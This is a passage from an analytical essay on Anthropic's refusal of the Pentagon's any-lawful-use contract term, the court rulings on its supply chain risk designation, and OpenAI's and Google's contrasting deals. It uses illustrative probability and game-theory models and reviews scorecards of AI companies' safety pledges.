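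App rankings reflect recent downloads, and most people who download a free app never pay for it. Anthropic would need about 417,000 extra subscribers at $20 a month to bring in $100 million a year, before the cost of serving them. That number is plausible for a product at the top of the charts, so new subscriptions alone might have replaced the contract's revenue. Several billion dollars of other business would have been much harder to replace.

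Anthropic's annualized revenue then grew from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a public offering, sometime before mid-June. Government lawyers cited this growth as evidence that the designation had not damaged the company's reputation. Lin gave the argument little weight because the injunction had blocked the measures for most of that period. The growth is also poor evidence that refusing the contract was profitable. Particle News reports that customer demand exceeded Anthropic's computing capacity, but nothing shows how much of that demand came from admiration for the refusal.

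The shortage of capacity does lower the cost of refusing a contract, however. A company that can't serve all its customers can resell the computing power freed by a canceled contract, so it loses less than the contract was worth. A rival with idle servers would have lost more by refusing the same contract.

### Two courts on what Anthropic was punished for

On 27 August Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, holding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Hegseth's announcement had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo justifying the designation complained about its conduct in the press. Lin noted that Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years while the government praised its work, and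 that no record of a supply chain concern predated the public argument.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the penalties went far beyond the contract. Trump's order covered agencies with no role in national security. Hegseth announced that military contractors must end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defense. Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no proper chance to respond, and that the law behind this designation covers the risk of sabotage by an adversary. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

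The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. It excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had since made its case to the Pentagon and lost.

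The two courts disagree directly on free speech. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its views on AI. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, read the 2018 law as requiring deceptive or subversive acts.

Both courts could be right about different measures. Refusing a contract term could lead the Pentagon to remove a product from its own systems and its contractors' work on them. The refusal doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a military supplier should have to cancel an unrelated contract with Anthropic. Those broader measures look like punishment for the public quarrel, as Lin concluded.

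### The price of the next refusal

If Lin is right, most of the firm's losses came from refusing publicly. Another firm could decline the any-lawful-use clause in private and lose little more than the contract. It would also gain less, because customers can't reward a refusal they never hear about. If the D.C. Circuit is right, refusing in private wouldn't protect a firm, and the government's lawyers have said so.

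Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's reasoning does seem to apply to other suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called AI a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Associated Press' *Judge* (2026) quotes government lawyers in San Francisco arguing similarly that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque". Every large model is opaque in this way, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than the others. Anthropic differed because the Pentagon had stopped trusting it, which could happen to any firm that refuses the Secretary's demands.

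Thayer, who supported the government in the appeal, takes a narrower position. He accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but says it can't become embedded in military systems and then keep a veto over lawful operations. Under that rule, a firm that stayed out from the start would lose only the contract. Anthropic's case is harder to classify because it was embedded but had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The designation also restricts its sales to defense contractors.

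Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that the company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations do (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge*, 2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the wider warning that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The docket showed no decision on the petition in mid-November.

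For now, the legal risk of refusing has probably risen. Before February, a supplier could dismiss the threat of a designation as a bluff. Suppliers now know that the Pentagon will carry out the threat and that an appeals court has upheld a designation. In the table's terms, k may have moved from 10 toward 16. Fewer firms will refuse at that level of risk, and some of those that sign will dislike the terms as much as Anthropic did. A refusal would be stronger evidence of commitment than Anthropic's was, because the next firm can't claim that it didn't expect to suffer for it.

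Anthropic's commercial success, however, suggests that a firm can survive the punishment. That offers little reassurance to a company that earns most of its money from defense or has no new model that other agencies want.

### Principle, branding or miscalculation

Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. In the model, both were claiming that r was large. Some evidence is consistent with this. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. In his leaked post of 27 February, he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", so he was plainly aware of the contrast with his main competitor.

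But Anthropic had imposed the two restrictions long before they could bring it publicity. From December onward, Amodei defended them in private emails to Michael, explaining why he thought Claude was unsuited to these uses. A company interested mainly in its image would have had less reason to argue in private for months. The emails also show that both men were irritated by the press coverage.

This supports the view that v was well above zero, though v need not be purely moral, since Anthropic's business would also suffer if an unreliable model killed the wrong people. Any principle behind the refusal was narrow, because the company had already dropped most of its other military restrictions, and in the same week as the refusal it weakened its policy on developing more powerful models.

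Branding and principle are also hard to separate in a company that uses its reputation for caution to attract staff and customers. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Such a company may refuse more to keep its own staff's respect than to win public praise. A firm with no commitment to the limits and no such reputation would have had less to lose by signing.

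The hardest explanation to rule out is that Anthropic miscalculated. Claude was hard to replace, Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, and talks were continuing, so Anthropic could reasonably have expected a compromise. On 4 March, Michael still thought one was close. If Anthropic believed Hegseth was bluffing, it saw little more at risk than a contract worth under 1% of its revenue, and even a firm only mildly committed to its red lines might have refused.

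Anthropic still did not accept the any-lawful-use clause after it learned the full consequences of refusing, but this is weaker evidence against miscalculation than it first appears. The government later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. Giving in afterwards might therefore have damaged Anthropic's reputation without recovering its business, and an uncommitted firm in that position would have held out too.

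The other three companies with 2025 contracts all accepted some version of the Pentagon's standard, which suggests that refusing was not obviously attractive. That favors the 89% estimate over the 67% one, but only weakly, because the Pentagon may have offered those companies different terms and is not known to have threatened any of them. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it would give up a small contract, and accept some risk of a much larger loss, to keep two restrictions. It doesn't show what the company would do if refusing were certain to cost a fifth of its revenue.

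## What signing a contract reveals

OpenAI accepted an any-lawful-use clause on the same day the government punished Anthropic for refusing one. Even if Anthropic's refusal is evidence of commitment, OpenAI's signature is evidence of a lack of it only if both firms faced the same choice, and outsiders know much more about what Anthropic turned down than about what OpenAI accepted. A firm can also sign for reasons that have little to do with how much it dislikes surveillance or autonomous weapons.

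Six explanations fit OpenAI's decision, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Weaker commitment | Internal records showing that OpenAI knew the contract allowed a use it had ruled out, and signed anyway |
| Better terms | A contract or draft containing a promise that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic |
| More faith in technical controls | Demands for those controls before the deal, and sacrifices to get them |
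| A different reading of the law | The same legal opinion in statements from before the deal |
| Better relations with the Pentagon | Officials giving OpenAI time or trust that they denied Anthropic |
| Haste | A short negotiation, then corrections that OpenAI made without outside pressure |

No internal records of this kind are public, so outsiders can judge OpenAI's commitment only by working out how much the other five explain.

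### Allowing for an offer outsiders can't see

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI is committed to its red lines. Suppose also that an uncommitted firm would sign with probability 0.9 whatever the terms, while a committed firm would sign the terms Anthropic refused with probability 0.2 and better terms with probability 0.8. These figures are invented, like the ones for Anthropic's refusal.

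If the outsider knows that OpenAI got the terms Anthropic refused, the chance that OpenAI is committed falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. If better terms were as likely as not, a committed firm's chance of signing is halfway between 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.5. The outsider's confidence that OpenAI is committed is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%.

| Chance that OpenAI's terms were better | Confidence after signing, starting from 50% | Confidence after signing, starting from 80% |
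|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 36% | 69% |
| 100% | 47% | 78% |

In this example, signing never raises confidence that a firm is committed to its red lines, because an uncommitted firm is always more likely to sign than a committed one. But if the terms were certainly better, signing hardly changes that confidence.

The signature is also evidence about the offer, since a committed firm rarely signs bad terms. An outsider who began with even odds on whether OpenAI was committed and whether it was offered better terms should now put the chance of better terms at 61%. Someone who began 80% sure of OpenAI's commitment should put it at 71%. So OpenAI's admirers can reasonably conclude that it must have negotiated a better deal, while its critics conclude from the same signature that it gave in.

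The 0.2 may also be too low. A committed firm might sign the refused terms more often if it trusted the Pentagon or thought the law already banned the worst uses. If the figure were 0.5, the outsider's estimate would be 36% even with equal terms.

### The last hours of Anthropic's talks

The best evidence about the terms comes from the afternoon of Friday 27 February. *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, a New York Times report by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes, draws on interviews with a dozen people who knew about the negotiations. Altman called Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. Within a day they had drafted a rough framework, so Michael went into Friday's talks with an alternative supplier almost ready.

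Michael was on a call with Anthropic executives when Trump's post appeared, and the two sides kept talking. He said the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. Anthropic wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use the company's technology on such data. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was in a meeting and needed more time. At 5:14 p.m., 13 minutes after the deadline, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

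Michael later gave a similar account from the other side. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes him complaining that Anthropic had wanted to stop the Pentagon from using any "PUBLIC" database, which he said would hurt military readiness. Because he and Anthropic agree on this but little else about that day, outsiders can be fairly confident that bulk data was the sticking point.

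Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI accepted on Friday night what Anthropic had refused that afternoon. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, he wrote that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", which cited existing legal authorities and included agreed safety mechanisms. Lewin was defending the administration and did not publish the offer. But the contract text that OpenAI released the next day supports him on surveillance, since it placed no limit on purchased data beyond existing law.

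Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, disagreed. He said that the Pentagon had not asked the company to support bulk analysis of Americans' data and that the agreement did not permit it. When asked which clause ruled it out, he could not point to one, and said that both sides interpreted the agreement this way. He may well have been right that the Pentagon never asked, but a customer with permission for "all lawful purposes" does not need to ask separately for a use it considers lawful.

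OpenAI may have done better on technical controls. Altman told staff on Friday afternoon that the government had agreed not to force a model to perform a task it refused, according to the timeline in Mowshowitz's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. If the contract contains that promise, a firm committed to its red lines could reasonably have valued it. But Lewin's mention of safety mechanisms suggests that the Pentagon may have offered Anthropic something similar.

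The evidence suggests that the terms on surveillance were equal as of 27 February, but the terms on technical controls remain uncertain. For someone worried mainly about surveillance, this supports an estimate toward the 18% end of the range, before accounting for OpenAI's trust in the Pentagon or its view of the law.

### OpenAI's request for equal terms

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. A firm that wanted to profit from its rival's exclusion would have had little reason to ask for this, so the request counts somewhat in OpenAI's favor. But OpenAI gave up little by making it, and if Anthropic had accepted the terms, nobody could have criticized OpenAI for signing something its rival wouldn't.

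Michael also said he wanted to give all the labs "the same exact terms because I need redundancy", in a podcast interview that Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*. Three weeks later, a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was nothing to discuss with Anthropic unless it agreed to any lawful use. OpenAI's contract permits any lawful use and also includes the later limit on bought data, so Hegseth's position didn't rule out offering Anthropic the same contract. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon made that offer.

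Google's deal in April suggests that the terms differed between firms. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other sections might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. If these readings are right, either the Pentagon didn't offer Google the March language or Google didn't insist on it.

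### A limit refused on Friday and granted on Monday

On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced contract language that restricts the use of commercially acquired data, the issue that had ended Anthropic's talks three days earlier. Altman had approached Michael to rework the deal after widespread criticism, according to Axios. The two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet formally signed it.

The Pentagon may have conceded less to OpenAI than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic asked for a promise to keep its technology away from such data, whereas OpenAI's clause may still allow some uses, such as single searches. OpenAI also had more leverage by Monday. The Pentagon had just blacklisted the only supplier with an established classified service, and Axios described the replacement deal as at risk unless the two sides dealt with the surveillance concerns.

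Personal relations probably mattered too. Frenkel and colleagues report that Michael preferred Altman, who had courted the Trump administration, to Amodei, whom Michael had publicly called a liar with a "God-complex". A Pentagon official told Axios that the department was always willing to have a reasonable discussion, as it had with OpenAI, and accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". Amodei could not get a few more minutes on Friday, while Altman could reopen a deal he had already announced. That is good evidence that the Pentagon treated the two firms differently, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have given in if officials had treated it as they treated Anthropic.

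There is also good evidence that the deal was made in haste. Altman said on Saturday that it "was definitely rushed" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He explained that OpenAI had moved quickly to calm the conflict between the military and the AI industry, at a time when people feared that the government might nationalize a lab or force one to supply its technology. The framework took about a day and the whole negotiation less than three, which is consistent with a rushed deal. But OpenAI had earlier work to build on, since records that Biddle obtained show that it had agreed to an expanded version of its 2025 contract on 6 February.

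The amendment itself is weaker evidence of OpenAI's commitment. A committed firm that had overlooked the problem of bought data would have fixed it, but so would an uncommitted firm facing angry customers and staff. The amendment would have been much better evidence if OpenAI had asked for it before anyone complained. The new language also didn't change the weapons clause. Bullock, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, welcomed the change on surveillance but noted that it didn't address autonomous weapons and wasn't presented as doing so.

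### OpenAI's view of the law and of its own controls

OpenAI might have signed in good faith because it believed the law already forbade what Anthropic feared. Altman's staff memo of 26 February had hinted at this view, so the company did not invent it afterward to defend the deal.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, went further once the deal was public. According to Transformer, she said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyze bought data on Americans in bulk. Yet the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it buys smartphone location data and doesn't think it needs a warrant. The National Security Agency, also part of the Pentagon, confirmed in 2024 that it buys browsing data.

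Mulligan was probably not naive about surveillance, because she managed the White House's response to Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. But that background also makes an innocent explanation somewhat easier to believe. Timothy Lee, editor of Understanding AI, noted that the Obama administration considered most of what Snowden revealed neither illegal nor improper. Someone who had worked on those policies could sincerely say that mass surveillance was illegal while defining the term more narrowly than most of the public does.

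Michael may have encouraged this reading. On 28 February he said that the Pentagon does not spy on Americans' domestic communications, "including via commercial collection", and that doing so would be unlawful (Mowshowitz reproduces the statement). A day earlier he had reportedly asked Anthropic for permission to analyze commercial data on Americans. The statement and the request are consistent only if analyzing location or browsing records doesn't count as spying on communications. If he told OpenAI something similar in private, its negotiators could have believed they had more protection than they did.

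The two firms also seem to have disagreed about technical controls before either knew how the dispute would end. A source told Axios on 27 February that OpenAI wanted cloud-only deployment and the main parts of what became its safety stack. Anthropic had considered cloud-only deployment and rejected it, partly because the Pentagon is moving its computing closer to the battlefield, according to The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarizes reporting by The Atlantic. So part of the disagreement was about engineering, and a firm can be wrong about that while caring just as much about autonomous weapons.

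Barak made a similar argument about the contract, saying that people at Anthropic "had unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff" because a supplier always depends partly on how the Pentagon interprets the terms. His argument is reasonable, given how hard those terms are to enforce. But it supports relying on the safety stack only if the Pentagon has to respect the stack's refusals.

One episode suggests that OpenAI was willing to bargain for its controls. OpenAI says it rejected the Pentagon's draft clause on "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon's lawyer eventually told Biddle that the released document was not the final version, and a spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The government had not released the correct document when Biddle's article appeared. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI turned down a request that would have weakened its safety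 stack, and did so before its rival's troubles had given it much leverage.

### What the staff protests show

Employees may be well placed to judge whether their company gave in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had signed the open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and the total later reached nearly 900. After the deal, Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called its additional contract language "window dressing". Another OpenAI researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that he personally didn't think the deal was worth it.

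Most of these critics probably knew little more about the contract than outsiders did. Nolan reports that OpenAI staff and independent analysts wanted independent lawyers to review the full text and share their analysis with concerned employees. Those employees would have had little need for this if they could have read the contract themselves. The protests are therefore better evidence of what employees wanted than of what OpenAI signed.

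Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization, and wrote that these lines "deserved more deliberation than they got". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* quotes a later post in which she called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost". Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that she also said she had deep respect for Altman. Her account is better evidence that OpenAI rushed than that it was indifferent to these limits, although a company that cared greatly about them might have been expected to define them before announcing a deal.

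*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names only one resignation over the deal by 10 March, Kalinowski's, which came after the amendment. Public criticism and the risk of further departures may have influenced OpenAI, but it had not yet lost many people. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, stayed and signed, in a personal capacity, a court brief supporting Anthropic.

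### Google's two decisions

Google had two months to study the criticism of OpenAI's first agreement, including the gap over bought data, before it signed its own in late April. Its reported terms still seem weaker than OpenAI's amended ones, and it can't plausibly blame haste. But Google had also seen what happened to Anthropic, and Nolan notes that it could argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. Fear of punishment makes a committed firm more likely to sign, so Google's signature is weaker evidence against its commitment than it would have been in January.

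Google's employees had less influence than in 2018, when protests led the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage. A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously said about 4,000 employees signed the petition against Maven, compared with around a thousand for the 2026 letter. The researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the new deal because Google had never clearly told them.

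But Google had also withdrawn from a more direct weapons project. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that Google told the government on 11 February that it was leaving. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The headline places the withdrawal on the same day as the classified deal, but that was when the news came out, about eleven weeks after Google left.

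If the ethics review was decisive, the withdrawal is informative about Google's principles, because Google kept its reasons quiet and so could not have been seeking praise from customers or staff. But Google sacrificed little, since it gave up only a chance at a prize and nobody is known to have threatened it. If the official explanation is true, we learn nothing about Google's principles from the withdrawal.

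The two decisions are consistent if Google objects to building a weapon itself but not to selling a general-purpose model that someone else might use in one. That distinction may matter a great deal to Google's engineers but very little to anyone the drones might hit, because the Pentagon could still use Google's model for work much like the drone contest, as long as the use was lawful.

### When two firms dislike the same use

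Competition can lead firms to sign even if they equally dislike what the customer will do. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two search-software firms, both think that one police use of their software would harm the city. The contract is worth 10, which they split if both sign. If either signs, the police go ahead, and each firm loses 8 from the harm, whether or not it signed.

The table shows what Alder gets. The last two rows also include the harm to Alder itself from taking part, such as guilt or the loss of staff who refuse to work on the project.

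| Alder's choice | Birch refuses | Birch signs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −8 |
| Sign, with no cost of taking part | 2 | −3 |
| Sign, with a cost of 3 | −1 | −6 |
| Sign, with a cost of 6 | −4 | −9 |

With no cost of taking part, Alder does better by signing, whether or not Birch signs. If Birch refuses, Alder gets 10 − 8 = 2 by signing and 0 by refusing. If Birch signs, Alder can't prevent the harm, so it gets −8 by refusing and 5 − 8 = −3 by signing for half the money. Birch reasons the same way, so both sign and get −3, although both would prefer to refuse together and get 0.

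With a cost of 6, Alder does better by refusing in either case. Suppose Alder bears this cost and Birch doesn't. Birch then signs and Alder refuses, even though they agree completely about how harmful the use is. An outsider who heard both sincerely condemn it in the same words would be wrong to expect them to act alike.

At a cost of 3, Alder refuses if it expects Birch to refuse and signs if it expects Birch to sign. The employees described a similar situation in their open letter, writing that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

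They were right for firms with a moderate cost of taking part. If the cost is zero, Alder will sign even if it knows that Birch will refuse. At a cost of 3, Birch's promise to refuse would have the same weakness as the stag hunter's.

Nobody knows these values for the real firms. Anthropic may have had more to lose by taking part, since it had built its reputation on caution, while OpenAI may have expected its technical controls to prevent the harm. The game also leaves out the government's threats, which made the consequences of refusing worse.

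### How a willing substitute weakens a refusal

If another supplier has already agreed to serve the customer, Alder can't prevent the use by refusing. It loses 8 whether or not it signs, so it only has to weigh the money against what it would lose by taking part. Refusing can still show that Alder dislikes being involved or values its reputation, but Alder can't be refusing in the hope of stopping the use.

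After Google left Project Maven, other companies took over the work and the program grew. In February 2026 OpenAI was a more credible replacement for Anthropic than xAI, which had already signed. Ma quotes Michael as saying he had been alarmed in January to realize how much the Pentagon depended on one supplier "without another alternative". By Friday 27 February he had OpenAI's framework, and the Pentagon could let the deadline pass without a long gap in its access to a leading model.

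Altman wanted to calm the dispute, and he publicly opposed the designation. Mowshowitz, a critic of the deal, accepts that Altman didn't mean to make things worse, but thinks OpenAI's readiness to sign may have encouraged Hegseth to escalate. The order of events supports this but doesn't prove it, because Hegseth had threatened the designation before Altman called Michael.

Each signature also makes the next one easier to defend. By May, Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the companies had let the administration play them off against one another when they should have "closed ranks" against the Pentagon.

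### Antitrust limits on a common front

If the AI firms had jointly refused to sell except on agreed terms, they might have broken the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal of this kind can count as one. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Those lawyers were also selling to a government, and they argued that their clients would benefit. In 1978 the Court had rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

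Both cases involved prices, so courts might be more sympathetic to a joint refusal to support mass surveillance. But a company's lawyers would be reluctant to test this, especially against the Pentagon. Each firm may legally decide on its own to refuse, even if it knows its rivals will probably do the same, and firms may jointly ask Congress to ban a use. They take a greater risk if they privately compare draft contracts and agree on which clauses to reject.

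A lawsuit filed in September shows that the risk extends to safety measures. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The subscribers rely largely on public statements from 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging an industry-wide slowdown and the leaders of the other firms voiced agreement. They object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own. The case concerns the pace of research rather than military contracts, and the claims are untested, but a public exchange about contract terms could attract a similar complaint. Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government should mediate such discussions "or at least enable" them.

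Secrecy rules are another obstacle. Kahn reports that OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing its full contract because the contract covers a classified system. OpenAI also wrote that it didn't know why Anthropic had been unable to reach the same deal. The Pentagon, by contrast, knows what it has offered every supplier and can choose how much to tell each one about the others. In March it planned a working group in which the leading labs and cloud providers would discuss AI policy with its officials. The firms could compare their concerns there, but only in front of their customer.

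## Whether AI companies have kept earlier safety pledges

Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's signature were single decisions that each firm made within days and under unusual pressure. Both firms and Google had already been making safety pledges for years, and some of those pledges later became hard to keep. How the firms treated those pledges is further evidence of how they would treat their red lines.

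### When a kept promise is informative

David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) why a good record can mislead. Their model can describe the only shop in a town, which faces a series of possible rivals. The owner can start a price war with each new rival or share the market. Most owners would rather share, because price wars lose money, but a few enjoy the fight. If rivals can't tell which kind of owner they face, an ordinary owner will fight the early ones too, to scare off the rest. As fewer possible rivals remain, an ordinary owner has less to gain from looking tough and eventually gives way. Because both kinds of owner fight at first, an observer can learn almost nothing from the early price wars about which kind runs the shop.

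An AI firm that cares little about its pledges also has a reason to keep them while they are cheap. Suppose an outsider gives even odds that a firm is committed to its pledges. If a pledge costs little, a committed firm keeps it 95% of the time and an uncommitted one 90%. If it costs a lot, the figures are 70% and 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the firm did | Outsider's confidence afterwards |
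|---|---|
| Kept one cheap pledge | 51% |
| Kept five cheap pledges | 57% |
| Kept one expensive pledge | 78% |
| Dropped one expensive pledge | 27% |

Real cases are harder to judge because a firm can change a pledge before it becomes difficult to keep. If the firm does so openly, it hasn't exactly broken its word, but people who relied on the pledge can no longer count on it.

### What the scorecards count

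In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies signed later. Their promises included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original text. They then searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

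The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. OpenAI met 25 indicators and Anthropic 24. That gap is too small to rank them, since the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

One company's score can also change an average substantially. The paper's abstract gives the average for protecting model weights as 17%, but its results give 22.9%. The paper's text and table give different scores for Palantir, 0% in one and 100% in the other, which is exactly enough to produce this gap.

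The scoring rules matter more than such slips. A company received a point if it had published evidence of a constructive step, even if it also did something contradictory. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio. But a company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it scored zero, although only one of the eight commitments required publication. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they recommend that companies disclose what they changed because of a commitment, since some would have taken the same steps anyway.

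At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep risks below its own thresholds. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had fallen short of at least one part of the promise. By November, eight of the twenty signatories at the time had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

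Checking whether a company follows its safety framework is much harder than checking whether it has one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that a reviewer may find compliance difficult to measure, making the assessment "highly open to interpretation". The promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder still to check, because the company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may therefore never have to admit that the promise applies.

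The latest large scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. They could weight the 37 indicators as they liked. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4), ahead of OpenAI (C, 2.28) and Google DeepMind (C, 2.01). xAI failed with 0.65.

These grades mainly measure good practice as the experts see it, so a company can fail without having broken any promise. The institute is also a campaigning organization, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

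The July edition was the first to include an indicator for military use, but it helps little in comparing Anthropic with OpenAI because the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They praised Anthropic's "good hard red lines" on issues such as domestic surveillance but criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

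Journalists asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. That is consistent with Anthropic's line on weapons, but if Amodei didn't know how the military had used Claude, he was relying on the Pentagon's word that a human had made the decision. Nobody scoring AI companies on their pledges can determine whether a firm's red lines have held if the firm itself can't.

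### Pledges about military work

Three large companies loosened their rules on military use between January 2024 and February 2025.

| Company and date | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No use for "military and warfare" | No use to harm people, which includes developing or using weapons | Simpler rules, and room for some national security work |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Same rule, with an exception for US agencies, their contractors and close allies | Helping the US and its allies defend themselves |
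| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Democracies should lead in AI amid global competition |

Google's pledge came out of employee protests against Project Maven. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and within a week it published principles that ruled out weapons. Leaked emails showed that executives had expected the work to bring in $15 million a year at first and perhaps $250 million later. That was substantial revenue to give up, but keeping the contract would have hurt Google too, since thousands of employees had objected and some had resigned.

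That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also said that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it may not have been able to win the contract anyway.

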